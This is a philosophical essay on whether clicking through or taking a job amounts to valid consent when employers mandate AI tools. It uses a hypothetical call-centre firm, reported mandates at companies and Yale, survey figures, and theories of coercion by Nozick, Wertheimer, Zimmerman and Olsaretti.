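# Can consent legitimize AI deployment when employees cannot refuse it?

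## What are employees asked to accept when AI comes to work, and can they refuse?

In compulsory AI adoption, an employer requires staff to use an AI system, or to work under one, and penalizes refusal, for example with a poor appraisal, a lost promotion or dismissal. The practice spread after 2023, as assistants that write text and code entered ordinary office work. Some employers defend it by citing their authority over how the job gets done, or gains in output. Others say that staff agreed to it by signing a policy, clicking through a notice or taking a job whose advertisement mentioned AI.

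When a person freely and knowingly agrees to an act that would otherwise wrong them, the act becomes permissible. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's consent. But an employee who refuses an AI system may lose income, standing or the job itself. Can agreement under those conditions still make the employer's conduct legitimate?

At a hypothetical firm, 200 employees answer customers by chat and telephone. One Monday the firm tells them to use an AI assistant that drafts their replies. The assistant logs every prompt (the instruction an employee types), and the firm counts each person's usage in the yearly appraisal. At first login, a screen sets out these terms above a button marked "I agree". The firm has made no arrangement for anyone who does not click, and by Friday all 200 have clicked.

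### Four things the click could cover

The firm now has 200 records of agreement, but it is unclear what the employees agreed to. The firm might later cite the same click in support of four different things.

| What the staff may have agreed to | What it means at the firm | What refusing would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Using an AI tool | They start from the assistant's draft instead of writing the reply themselves | Writing replies by hand |
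| Having data collected and scored | The firm keeps their prompts and turns usage into part of an appraisal | Using the assistant without a named log or a usage score |
| Having their work or likeness used to train or imitate | The firm tunes a model on their chats, or copies a voice for the telephone line | Using the assistant while keeping chats and voice out of any training |
| The job itself | They work under the firm's instructions for pay | Resigning, or turning down the offer |

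Employees may have different objections to using an AI tool, having managers read their prompts, and having their chats used to train a model. An employee who dislikes the tool may worry about losing a skill or being blamed for a wrong answer it drafted. Someone who likes the tool may still object to a manager reading their prompts, which record what they did not know and had to ask. The effects of training outlast the job, because a model tuned on an employee's chats stays in use after the employee leaves and may be the reason they left.

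Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. So even if the 200 had validly agreed to the logging, they would not have agreed to how many customers an hour the firm may now expect each of them to serve. Aloisi and De Stefano add that workers may have to produce more because AI supposedly speeds them up, while they spend much of their time checking and correcting its output.

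An employee could make any of the first three refusals in the table and keep the job. A firm could let staff use the assistant without keeping a named log, or keep a log and never train on it. The invented firm makes staff accept everything with one button, so the only refusal left is the last one, resignation. The firm chose this design, and that choice affects how far the click can count as consent.

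In many cases, employees do not even have a button to accept or decline AI. Aloisi and De Stefano describe algorithms that allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures. Employees work under these systems without operating them, so they cannot decline to be scheduled by a program the way they can decline to open a chat window. An employer that claims they agreed has to point to the contract or a general policy.

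### Consent and its lookalikes

Three of the 200 employees clicked for different reasons. Ana has wanted such a tool for a year and would have asked for it. Ben did not read the screen, since nothing he could do would change the plan. Carla objects to the logging but has an appraisal in six weeks. The firm's log contains the same entry for each of them. Ana's click is the best candidate for consent. Ben and Carla acquiesced because objecting looked pointless to him and risky to her. Philosophers disagree about how much pressure invalidates consent, so Carla's case is debatable, but the log alone is not enough to determine whether any of the three consented.

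Employers also describe some procedures as agreement when they never asked workers to agree. When a firm gives notice, it tells workers what will happen and needs no reply. When it consults them, it asks for their views before deciding but may then decide against them. When it bargains, it has to negotiate terms with the workers' representatives, who have some means of holding out. Aloisi and De Stefano insist on the difference between consultation and bargaining. They argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover both the system's introduction and its design. They are arguing for a chapter on algorithmic management in the European Union's planned Quality Jobs Act, but the distinction holds whatever one thinks of that reform.

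If an employee's refusal would change neither the rollout nor that employee's duties, the firm's screen only gives notice and records the employee's acknowledgment. The record proves that the employee saw the terms, which matters in a later dispute about whether anyone knew of the logging, but it does not show that the employee had any part in the decision.

Many employees are not even given clear notice of AI at work. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that one in five American employees polled by Gallup in the second quarter of 2026 did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI tools, a share unchanged from earlier quarters. Some of them presumably work for organisations that have not. The others cannot consent to the tools, because they have not heard of them.

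### What refusing costs

Employees can nearly always refuse in the literal sense, but they have to accept the consequences, which vary a great deal.

The heaviest penalty for not using AI at work is dismissal. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that the company had bought licences for two AI coding assistants and that colleagues expected adoption to take months. He said he instead gave engineers until the end of the week to start using them, called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting, and fired the ones without a good reason. The acceptable reason he mentioned was having just returned from a trip, and he did not mention excusing anyone for objecting to the tools. Engineers only had to start using the software, so the firings look more like a test of willingness than a response to poor work.

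Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the business software company IgniteTech, told *Fortune* in 2025 that the company had replaced nearly 80 per cent of its staff, beginning in 2023, after many resisted a turn to AI that included Mondays reserved for AI work. That figure covers all the staff replaced, so it may include people who were slow, or unsuited to the new work, but never refused anything.

Employers can also apply pressure short of dismissal through performance reviews. *Business Insider* reported in November 2025 that Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, had told staff in a memo that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in reviews from 2026. KPMG, the accounting firm, also planned to bring AI use into its annual reviews, according to press reports. A review seldom ends a career by itself, but it affects pay and promotion, and the employee may never learn how much AI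 use counted. A review that measures impact leaves some room for a person who gets the same results by other means, though less if the results must come from AI. The invented firm counts usage instead, so an excellent customer service worker who writes every reply without AI scores zero.

Usage targets spread the pressure over a group. The *Financial Times*, citing employees, reported in February 2026 that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. Such a target allows one developer in five to abstain, but a manager who has to meet it has a reason to press each person who does, and each abstention leaves less room for others. These cases come from technology and professional services, and the Meta and Amazon accounts rest on internal documents and staff testimony, so they show that such mandates exist and how they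 work, but not how common they are.

The lightest form of compulsion is pressure to use AI where no rule requires it. In 2024 Yale University invested 150 million dollars in its AI programme and launched Clarity, its own AI assistant. Yale says that AI use is not mandatory, but *Artificial University*, a study by Local 34-UNITE HERE of the 3,933 clerical and technical workers it represents there, found that many came under steady pressure from managers to train on AI and to use it.

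Dana Greene, a senior administrative assistant in the School of Public Health, told the union that her manager made the department attend an AI training meeting in October 2025 and then encouraged staff to use AI at about every other team meeting. In individual meetings, the manager suggested that Greene ask Clarity first about matters she would previously have brought to the manager, such as the university's travel rules. None of these suggestions is an order, and a single one would be ordinary advice. They put pressure on Greene because they are repeated and because they come from the person whose help she would otherwise seek. The union adds that Yale has no protections for workers who make a costly mistake by following an AI answer.

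Pressure to use AI grew in the Office of Development, which handles the university's donors. A worker there, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said that by April 2025 AI use had become a "mandatory and non-negotiable" part of the job. The same worker quoted a job advertisement for the department that sought a candidate who "successfully engages" with the university's AI platforms. Existing staff can at least cite the official policy that AI is optional, although doing so means challenging the person who assigns their work. New hires face the expectation before they have the job, and a manager could later say that they accepted it by applying.

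Tamera Sternberger, who works in the same office, lost part of her job to the tool without having to use it. Until autumn 2025, she drafted and revised fundraising emails with her manager over several weeks. She reported that managers now produce almost all of that text with AI, and she organises the logistics of student events. Even if her right to decline Clarity had been respected, it would not have helped her, because other people's use of the tool changed her work. Asking employees to consent only to their own use of a tool is not enough if it also changes the jobs of people who don't use it.

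The union is an interested party, and it gathered evidence while preparing to negotiate its 2027 contract. In its March 2025 survey, 719 of 2,455 respondents (29 per cent) said that AI or automation was in use in their departments, but this figure does not measure how many felt pressure to use it. The finding about pressure comes from individual testimony, which is good evidence of how an optional tool can become compulsory but weak evidence of how many Yale workers have experienced this. The dispute was still unresolved when *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* (Glesby, 2026) reported on the unions' demands at the end of October. Some contracts elsewhere forbid mandates outright, with varying success against this kind of pressure.

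### How many people this concerns

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives regularly updated results from a random sample of American employees, reports that in August 2026, 53 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. Some 49 per cent said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26 per cent said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Daily use was 44 per cent in technology and between 8 and 17 per cent in most other industries.

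AI use at work in Europe looks broadly similar. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports on a European Central Bank survey of August 2026, in which 44 per cent of employed respondents used AI at work at least weekly and around 18 per cent daily. The sample and questions differ from Gallup's, so the gap between 44 and 32 per cent is weak evidence of which workforce uses AI more. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) gives an earlier and broader figure of 30 per cent of workers in the EU. Workers in that survey described largely positive experiences, although the Commission noted that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress.

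None of this measures compulsion. A person who uses AI daily may love it, have orders to use it, or both. Gallup names managers' support as the strongest driver of adoption. In organisations that have brought in AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it several times a week. Gallup treats that support as help, and for many employees it surely is. Yet Greene's manager at Yale would probably also count as supportive. A survey answer doesn't show whether an employee could have ignored her manager's encouragement.

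The best recent source on systems that people work under is the October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey. This edition surveyed small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones, rather than workers. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent of these companies used AI or algorithmic management, meaning systems that help managers organise staff or decide about tasks, schedules and performance, and another 21 per cent planned to. Uses included customer service (47 per cent), monitoring performance and productivity (36 per cent) and planning or scheduling (30 per cent).

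The 47 per cent for customer service is presumably a share of the firms that use these systems, since only 42 per cent of all the firms surveyed used any. If the 36 per cent has the same base, about 15 per cent of the firms surveyed monitor performance with these systems. That is still a large number of workplaces, but well under half of what it would be if the 36 per cent applied to all the firms. Among employers, 49 per cent did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, and 90 per cent said that people take the decisions. That would not help Carla much, because the manager who decides still reads her usage score first.

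Articles about AI mandates often quote a precise share of companies that now require staff to use AI. Companies that sell AI tools, training or personnel software commission and publicise the surveys behind these numbers, and they benefit when managers read that most competitors have already made AI compulsory. In these surveys, "require" can mean anything from one compulsory training session to a rule enforced by dismissal. No reliable figure exists for the share of employees who would be penalised for refusing.

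### Whether workers feel able to say no

Since counting does not reach the question, the better evidence comes from researchers who asked workers directly. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, did so just before the present wave of mandates, with participants whom they recruited in August 2022. They held six focus groups with 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, among them software developers, managers, legal professionals and union organisers. (Last-minute rescheduling reduced one of the six groups to a single interviewee.)

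The researchers, from Microsoft Research and three American universities, presented participants with an imaginary app named Amellio. It would passively collect data through a person's work computer and a wearable sensor and report on that person's wellbeing. Using it was optional, though managers encouraged it. Participants judged the app's consent form against a standard borrowed from sexual ethics, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

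Amellio was optional, but many participants doubted that they could refuse it. One feared damaging the relationship with a manager, and another mentioned not wanting to disobey or disappoint. The researchers had offered a conversation with the manager about the app as a safeguard, but a union organiser described it as "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another participant thought of warehouse workers who had presumably signed a form agreeing to wear a tracking band: "But the recourse is, well, then you won't work here." Several regarded consent at work as tacit or expected, and one traced this to the "overarching agreement" between employee and employer. On that view, this agreement, the fourth object in the table, covers the other three.

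The researchers also showed participants an improved form that gave more information and let them choose which data to share. Participants liked it better, but one still felt that it assumed a yes. The better design helped meet the standard's requirements that consent be informed and specific, though it did little to make consent free. This suggests that splitting the 200-person firm's single button into four would be an improvement but would not change Carla's appraisal.

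One software developer disagreed. He or she found it coercive to single out an individual but thought a request to all employees alike would be fine. A general rollout does remove the pressure of being singled out, but each of the 200 employees still faces any penalty for refusing.

In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) studied the third object of consent, the use of people's work to train AI models. They interviewed 20 professionals in visual art and design, writing and programming for about an hour each. Twelve were company employees and eight freelancers. Almost all wanted their employer, publisher or platform to ask before training a model on their work, and to explain how long it would keep that work and whether it would still use it after they left.

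Workers who want to be asked for consent cannot always refuse. A software engineer at a large Canadian company said of his employer that "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Kyi and colleagues concluded that where work is scarce and pay is falling, workers may be free to refuse only in theory. They recommend protecting workers who decline from any direct or indirect penalty, a condition that resembles the GDPR's test for valid consent. They also recommend asking again as the technology changes. One interviewee did not mind a model learning from his code while the tools were weak, but would be far more reluctant once they could threaten his job prospects. A single request would not be enough for him, because consent given today would cover a system whose abilities neither he nor his employer could yet describe.

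Both studies are small, and neither used a random sample. Chowdhary and colleagues sought out people used to negotiating privacy under unequal power, who may be quicker than most to see coercion, and asked them about a hypothetical app. Kyi and colleagues found their interviewees, whose average age was under 29, through acquaintances and a freelancing website. The studies are evidence of why people don't refuse, but not of how common each reason is.

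One of those reasons has little to do with fear. The few interviewees who saw no need for consent were employees, and they said the company owned what they made in working hours. As one engineer put it, "They own it and it's their code". Many also considered their salary adequate payment for the training, as long as they still worked there. These people did not report feeling coerced, and it would be condescending to insist that they were. But they were not consenting to the training either, because they thought their employer already had the right to do it, which left them nothing to grant or withhold.

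## When does saying yes count as consent?

The engineers who thought their employer already owned their code were right that consent matters only where the other party would otherwise lack permission. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, describes consent as a power to release others from duties they owe us. A stranger has a duty not to touch you, use your car or read your private records, and your voluntary, informed yes lifts that duty.

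Most philosophers explain the value of this power by the control it gives people over their own lives. Healey thinks control is only part of it. He imagines a wife who can stop her husband's advances by putting up a protective barrier at will. She has complete control over whether he touches her, but something is badly wrong with the marriage if she needs the barrier, because her husband does not treat her answer as a reason. Healey's argument is about close relationships, not employment, but it also fits the invented firm with its 200 customer service workers. The firm had settled on its AI assistant before the login screen appeared, so no answer from the staff could have influenced the decision.

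### What a valid yes needs

Kiener's *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) gives three conditions for valid consent to a medical procedure: competence, information and voluntariness. A doctor who operates when one of them is missing wrongs the patient, even if the patient said yes. Consent must also be for something specific. Permission to remove an appendix does not cover removing a kidney, and the firm's single button does not specify what employees are agreeing to. People can usually withdraw their consent.

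Working adults are usually competent to consent, but they are often poorly informed. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, an article on women in India whom foreign couples pay to carry a child, includes in the information condition an opportunity to digest and understand what one has learned. The surrogates' contracts were in English, which almost none of them could read. The 200 employees can read their screen, but a firm that makes them accept the terms before they can serve their first customer of the day gives them little chance to think. Ben clicked without reading, so he didn't know what he was agreeing to, only that the firm wanted him to click.

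A person can withdraw consent but remains bound by a contract. A patient who has agreed to an examination can stop it halfway, whereas someone who has promised to work until June owes the work until June. If an employee withdrew consent to logging, the firm could stop logging their chats the next morning. It could not easily remove those chats from a model it had already tuned on them, so it would have to warn staff of this before asking for their consent.

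### Threats, offers and the baseline

Voluntariness is the hardest condition to pin down, and whether Carla's yes counts as consent, with her appraisal six weeks away, depends on it. The usual view is that coercion destroys voluntariness. The modern debate about coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people coerce by making threats, not offers. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing, while an offer proposes to make them better off for accepting. Telling the two apart requires a situation to compare the proposal with, which Nozick called the baseline.

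Nozick distinguished threats from offers using two baselines, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. The baselines agree when a robber demands your money or your life, because people neither expect robbers to shoot them nor deserve it. They differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, and who one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner should not beat him at all, or own him. When the baselines conflict, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so Nozick counted the proposal as a threat.

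Suppose the firm's login screen adds a sentence saying that the firm will dismiss anyone who declines. Under a status quo baseline, we compare the new terms with last week, when all 200 employees had their jobs and nobody logged their prompts, so the new sentence is a threat to every one of them. Someone who applies next month has no job to lose, so the same terms are part of an offer. A status quo baseline protects people from changes for the worse, but it does nothing for a new colleague who works under identical conditions.

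If the baseline is what the law allows, whether the sentence on the screen is a threat depends on where the firm is. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss staff without giving a reason. An employee there who loses the job for refusing the assistant ends up no worse off than the law allows, so the sentence is not a threat. Many European countries require a valid reason for dismissal, and if refusing to let a firm log one's prompts does not count as one, the same sentence is a threat.

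With a moral baseline, whether a proposal is coercive depends on what the firm owes its staff, whatever the law says. Kiener contrasts "Sleep with me or I will fire you", which is coercive, with "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you", which on this approach is a legitimate proposal. People who regard the firm's software as part of the job will see the login screen as the second kind of proposal. Others will say that a customer service worker has no duty to give managers a named record of everything she had to ask.

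The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave this approach its best-known form. According to Gauthier's *Just Bargains*, Wertheimer held that one person coerces another only if the other has no reasonable choice but to accept the proposal, and only if refusing would leave her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer meets both criteria, because swimmers have a right to expect more of lifeguards. A prosecutor who offers a lesser charge in return for a guilty plea may leave the defendant just as little choice, but does not coerce her, because she has no right to escape the heavier charge.

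Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, uses a pair of cases adapted from Wertheimer to show why so many philosophers accept this. A private pharmacist charges a patient a fair 50 dollars for medicine that the patient urgently needs. A corrupt public pharmacist, who must dispense it free, demands 50 dollars as a bribe. Both patients have the same money, need and lack of choice, but only the second can claim the money back. The firm resembles the corrupt pharmacist if the 200 employees have a right to keep their jobs without having their prompts logged, and the private pharmacist if they have no such right.

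Nozick's 1969 rule and Wertheimer's criteria can lead to opposite results here. Nozick discussed a drug dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for 20 dollars and now also demands an unpleasant favour. The dealer never owed the addict the drug, yet Nozick called the new demand a threat because the addict prefers the old arrangement. By the same reasoning, the firm threatens Carla even if it never owed her a job without logging. By 1974, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick had moved closer to the position Wertheimer later developed. He argued that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

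The moral baseline makes the argument about consent depend on a prior argument about what employers may demand. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objected that if coercion were a matter of prior rights, we would have to settle the real dispute before we could say whether employers coerce workers, and by then nobody would care. Defenders of the moral baseline reply that only wrongful pressure can invalidate consent. They have a point, because, as Kiener notes, many of their opponents concede that they too need some value judgement to say when pressure is bad enough to invalidate consent. So anyone who says the click at the firm is valid because nobody threatened the staff has to explain first why the firm may dismiss them for refusing.

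### Whether an offer can coerce

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that people could apply without first deciding whether capitalism is just. He kept the normally expected course of events as the baseline and accepted that most wage proposals are offers, because workers are usually glad to get them. But he argued that some offers coerce, and used an example of two factories on an island to show how these differ from offers that don't.

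In Zimmerman's example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a miserable job that will keep him from starving. A second factory owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, reaches the man first and offers him an equally bad job. Both owners exploit the man, and he would be wise to accept either offer. Zimmerman argues that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper cut him off from the better jobs on the mainland.

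On Zimmerman's account, a wage offer is coercive if workers would strongly prefer a different situation to the one in which they receive it, that situation is technologically and economically feasible, and employers actively prevent them from having it. The preference must be strong because small losses do not coerce. Zimmerman compares how well off a person is after complying with how well off he is after refusing and suffering the penalty, and requires the difference to reach a threshold, which he admits is imprecise. He is sure that being killed by a robber would exceed it, but not whether a threat to throw ink on someone's 200-dollar blazer would reach it.

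An AI assistant without a named log is clearly feasible, since the firm could switch off the logging. It is less clear whether the firm *prevents* its staff from having such an assistant or merely declines to provide it. A short reference article, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports Lawrence Alexander's objection that employers could always hand over all their capital to their workers. If failing to do so counted as prevention, almost every job offer in a capitalist economy would be coercive, and the label would be uninformative. Zimmerman partly answers this by letting an employer's costs count against feasibility when the employer only withholds something, but he leaves open whether control over capital amounts to withholding or preventing.

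A firm clearly closes off its workers' alternatives, as the kidnapper did, if it gets competitors to promise not to hire them or enforces a clause forbidding them to work elsewhere in the trade. Zimmerman's test gives no clear result if every call centre in town separately decides to log prompts. No single firm coerces the worker, because she would face the same choice without that firm's offer. Her position may look coercive when compared with a world in which none of the firms made such offers. But the firms would still have to be preventing that world, and Zimmerman did not know how much coordination among employers this requires.

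### Having no acceptable alternative

Nozick, Wertheimer and Zimmerman all look for a coercer, while the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti looks at the chooser's reason for choosing. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a short reply to a critic, she defines a choice as voluntary unless the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. An objective standard of well-being determines what is acceptable, so somebody who considers champagne the only drink worth having still drinks it voluntarily.

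Two of her examples, retold in Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), show how voluntariness differs from freedom. Daisy lives in a desert city and would like to leave, but she would die on the way. Nobody stops her, so she is free to go, yet she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an impenetrable fence, but she is happy there and has never wanted to leave. She isn't free to go, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

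Colburn, whom Olsaretti was replying to, adds that what people believe about their options also matters. A bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint acts non-voluntarily even if, unknown to her, the gun is empty. Olsaretti accepts this. She rejects Colburn's other proposal, that an option should count as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser or someone whose welfare the chooser treats as her own, and not because it is morally wrong. Colburn worries that without this limit, someone who saves a drowning baby because nothing else would be morally acceptable would count as acting non-voluntarily.

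Olsaretti's account does not always favour the worker. Colburn puts the threshold at a loss that someone could not reasonably be expected to bear. A poor appraisal is unpleasant, but most people can bear one, so Carla's click may well be voluntary in Olsaretti's sense, although it results from a threat if the baseline is the status quo.

### Surgery or death

A surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die unless he amputates her leg. She signs the consent form because the alternative is unacceptable. Her choice is not voluntary on Olsaretti's definition, yet hardly anyone thinks that her consent is invalid or that the surgeon commits battery. Forbidding the operation because she needs it too badly to refuse would be absurd. Wertheimer used this case to argue that having no good options does not in itself undermine consent.

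An attractive defence of Olsaretti would separate whether a yes gives permission from whether it makes someone responsible for what follows, though this gives up the idea that a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough to invalidate consent. She developed her account to say when people are responsible for their choices and can fairly be left with the consequences. The patient's yes might therefore authorise the surgeon without meaning that she must bear the whole cost of the operation alone. In the same way, Carla's click could permit the logging without making her answerable for whatever followed from it.

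The better reply is to ask who took away the alternatives. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* compares the sick patient with someone whom an assailant threatens to kill unless he gives a kidney to the assailant's sister. Both face death if they refuse, but only the second person's consent is defective, because someone else's wrongdoing put him in that position. The article adds that his consent is defective even if the surgeon who removes the kidney knows nothing of the threat, so consent can be invalid even when the person who receives it has done nothing wrong.

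Who gains from the yes also matters. Gauthier compares the gangrene patient with a mother in another of Wertheimer's cases. Her child will die without an operation that the state will not pay for, and a millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thought her consent was valid because the millionaire owed her nothing. Gauthier objects that the millionaire exploits the mother's bad luck for his own benefit, whereas the surgeon takes no advantage of his patient's.

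In Gauthier's account, the patient would most like to live with both legs, but nature rules that out. The mother would most like her child to have the operation without the affair, and only social arrangements rule that out. Forbidding surgeons to propose amputations would not help patients, because it would not make their disease less dangerous. But people who profit from others' lack of choice sometimes offer better terms when the law forbids worse ones. For example, employers forbidden to demand sex in return for a job still need workers and have to hire them on decent terms.

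The same exercise puts the 200 closer to the mother than to the patient. Carla would most like to keep her job and use the assistant without a named log. Her second choice is the job with the log, and her last is no job. The firm rules out her first choice for its own purposes, and could restore it by changing the settings. The surgery case therefore cannot settle the matter in the firm's favour. This does not show that the firm acts wrongly, since every employer benefits from the conditions it sets and may have good reasons for them.

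Olsaretti moved some way towards this reply herself. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, quotes her suggestion that a forced exchange may be unjust only when one party is "intentionally and avoidably contributing" to the other's being forced. A guide does nothing wrong by letting a lost traveller follow him out of the desert, but he does wrong if he first makes the traveller agree to work for ten years at subsistence wages. Bornschein doubts that even the second guide contributes to the forcing, since he did not get the traveller lost. That doubt does not apply to the firm, because it wrote the rule that puts the job at risk.

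### Three employees, four accounts

If the firm will dismiss anyone who refuses, three of the 200 employees are in different positions. Eve dislikes the logging, but has a year's savings and two job offers at similar pay. Daniel dislikes it just as much, but his visa depends on this job, so losing it would mean taking his children out of school and leaving the country. Ana, as before, wanted the tool and would have clicked even if there were no penalty for refusing.

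| Account | Eve (savings, other offers) | Daniel (visa tied to the job) | Ana (wants the tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick in 1969, status quo baseline | The firm threatens her, but she has little to lose | The firm coerces him | The firm threatens her, but that is not why she clicks |
| Wertheimer, moral baseline | No coercion, because she has a reasonable alternative | Coercion only if the firm has no right to dismiss him for refusing | No coercion |
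| Zimmerman | No coercion, because she can get better terms elsewhere | Coercion, because he had better terms last week | No coercion |
| Olsaretti | Voluntary | Not voluntary, whatever the firm's rights | Voluntary |

All four accounts count Ana's yes as consent, at least to the tool, and for much the same reason, because the penalty doesn't influence her decision. Henden and Bærøe (2015) explain in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* that, on Olsaretti's account, a person with no acceptable alternative can still choose voluntarily if she likes the option enough to choose it for its own sake. So Ana's yes would be voluntary even if she had Daniel's visa.

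Eve's case is nearly as easy. Zimmerman says that a shopkeeper who raises his prices coerces nobody who can buy more cheaply elsewhere, and the firm has treated Eve similarly. But if the firm has no right to dismiss her, her ability to leave may not excuse it. Garnett describes a customs officer who illegally threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays a bribe of 100 dollars. Replacing the tie would cost 110 dollars, so the traveller could easily refuse, yet Garnett thinks he can still claim his money back. Wertheimer requires that the victim have no reasonable choice, which suggests that the traveller was not coerced.

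These accounts give different results in Daniel's case. Much of his weakness comes from the state, which tied his visa to the job, but on Wertheimer's account only his rights against the firm count. On Olsaretti's account, the source of the weakness makes no difference, unless she adds the condition about contributing to the forcing. On Zimmerman's account, it matters whether Daniel joined before or after the rule came in. If he had joined after, the firm would have been making him an offer, and it would have coerced him only if it had helped keep him out of better jobs. Otherwise it would resemble the second factory owner on the island, who exploits a man that someone else stranded.

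Garnett explains why this disagreement has lasted so long by proposing that "coercion" covers both a wrong that one person does to another and the bad condition of being subject to another's will. A firm that acts within its rights may do Daniel no wrong, but it still has him in its power. Eve has other acceptable offers, so she is not subject to any single employer.

On Wertheimer's account, a firm can rely on Daniel's yes only after showing that it has the right to dismiss him for refusing. Its case then rests mainly on its rights as an employer, but his consent still matters. Even with the right to dismiss him, the firm would not be entitled to copy his voice for its telephone line after he had said no and left.

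Discounting Daniel's yes could hurt people like him, however. Bornschein objects to Olsaretti that if nobody could enforce contracts that people accept because they have no alternative, the poorest would find it harder to borrow, trade and escape from poverty. Similarly, a firm that could rely only on the consent of people like Eve might stop hiring people like Daniel. The firm cannot tell from its log which employees are like Daniel, and asking about their savings and visas would be worse than the logging. It would be simpler to remove the penalty for everybody, which is roughly what the legal test of detriment requires when European employers rely on consent.

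None of these accounts deals well with the case of Dana Greene, the Yale administrator whose manager kept encouraging her to use the university's AI assistant but made no threats. Kiener's article on nudges handles her case better. He describes a researcher who asks a man to join a clinical trial during a live television show, where saying no would be embarrassing. The man understands what the researcher is doing and says yes. Kiener proposes that such influences undermine voluntary consent when nobody could justify them to the person being influenced. A manager could presumably justify a training session to Greene. It would be harder to justify sending her to a chatbot with questions she used to bring to the manager, unless the chatbot answers them at least as well.

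### When consent fails

A lack of valid consent doesn't by itself make the firm's conduct wrong. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* discusses what might justify treatment given without any consent or with invalid consent, both of which it calls "non-consensual". On Garnett's view, a fair penalty does no wrong to someone who avoids driving drunk only because of it, although he never agreed to it. Zimmerman wrote that even if wage offers are coercive, it follows only that they are wrong unless something outweighs the coercion.

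So if Daniel's yes is invalid, the firm loses one justification for logging his prompts, and whether it has another depends partly on what it wants to do. Changing the software he uses to write replies may fall within the firm's authority over the job, in which case it never needed his consent. Copying his voice without his consent is much harder to defend, because the voice is his and goes with him when he leaves. The log and the usage score fall between these two cases. To justify them, the firm would have to give reasons that hold whether or not he clicked, such as handling complaints or protecting customers.

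Such a reason may still not be enough. *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, which considers whether courts may impose medical treatment on offenders, points out that even if consent is not generally necessary, it may be required where obtaining it takes little sacrifice. For the firm, asking properly would mean letting staff use the assistant without a named log. It would lose a usage score, which is a poor measure of how well anyone serves customers.

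## Does taking or keeping a job amount to consenting to AI?

An employer could say that the login screen never mattered. Its staff agreed to follow instructions when they took the job, so it needs no separate yes for each new piece of software. The defence has four premises:

1. The employee freely took the job.
2. The job includes obeying the employer's reasonable instructions.
3. An order to use an AI system is a reasonable instruction.
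4. An employee who dislikes the order may leave.

Supposedly, then, an employee who stays has consented to the AI system. This argument avoids most of the problems with treating a click as consent. On this view, it doesn't matter that Ben never read the screen, and the pressure from Carla's appraisal is only an ordinary part of a job she chose. The argument also treats employees as adults who can decide what work to do and for whom.

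Suppose Farid joined the hypothetical firm in 2015. Under his contract, he answers customers' enquiries and carries out any other duties the firm reasonably requires. At the time, nobody at the firm was thinking of a program that would draft his replies, keep his prompts and learn from his chats.

### Freely taking the job

Like most applicants, Farid got a take-it-or-leave-it offer and could not wait indefinitely for a better one. Davidov (2025), a labour lawyer, argues in *A Theory of the Contract of Employment* that this sort of agreement lies between full consent and coercion by the employer. He calls it "questionable consent". The libertarian blog post *Employment, Coercion, and Voting* defends the stronger view that a worker who dislikes her job and can find no other that she would like still consents to it. Her circumstances may coerce her, the blogger says, but no person does.

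In *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that this dispute about voluntariness misses the main issue, which is what kind of government at work is legitimate, however freely people enter it. A typical new employee negotiates nothing. She gets a uniform, a mop or an office key, and learns when to turn up. Property, company and employment law have already settled who gives the orders and who can dismiss whom. Employer and employee change that arrangement only slightly, much as a prenuptial agreement slightly changes the legal terms of marriage.

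Her point does not show that Farid was forced, since people also marry freely on terms they did not write. But her point limits how much his free choice can prove, because people can willingly enter an institution whose rules are unfair.

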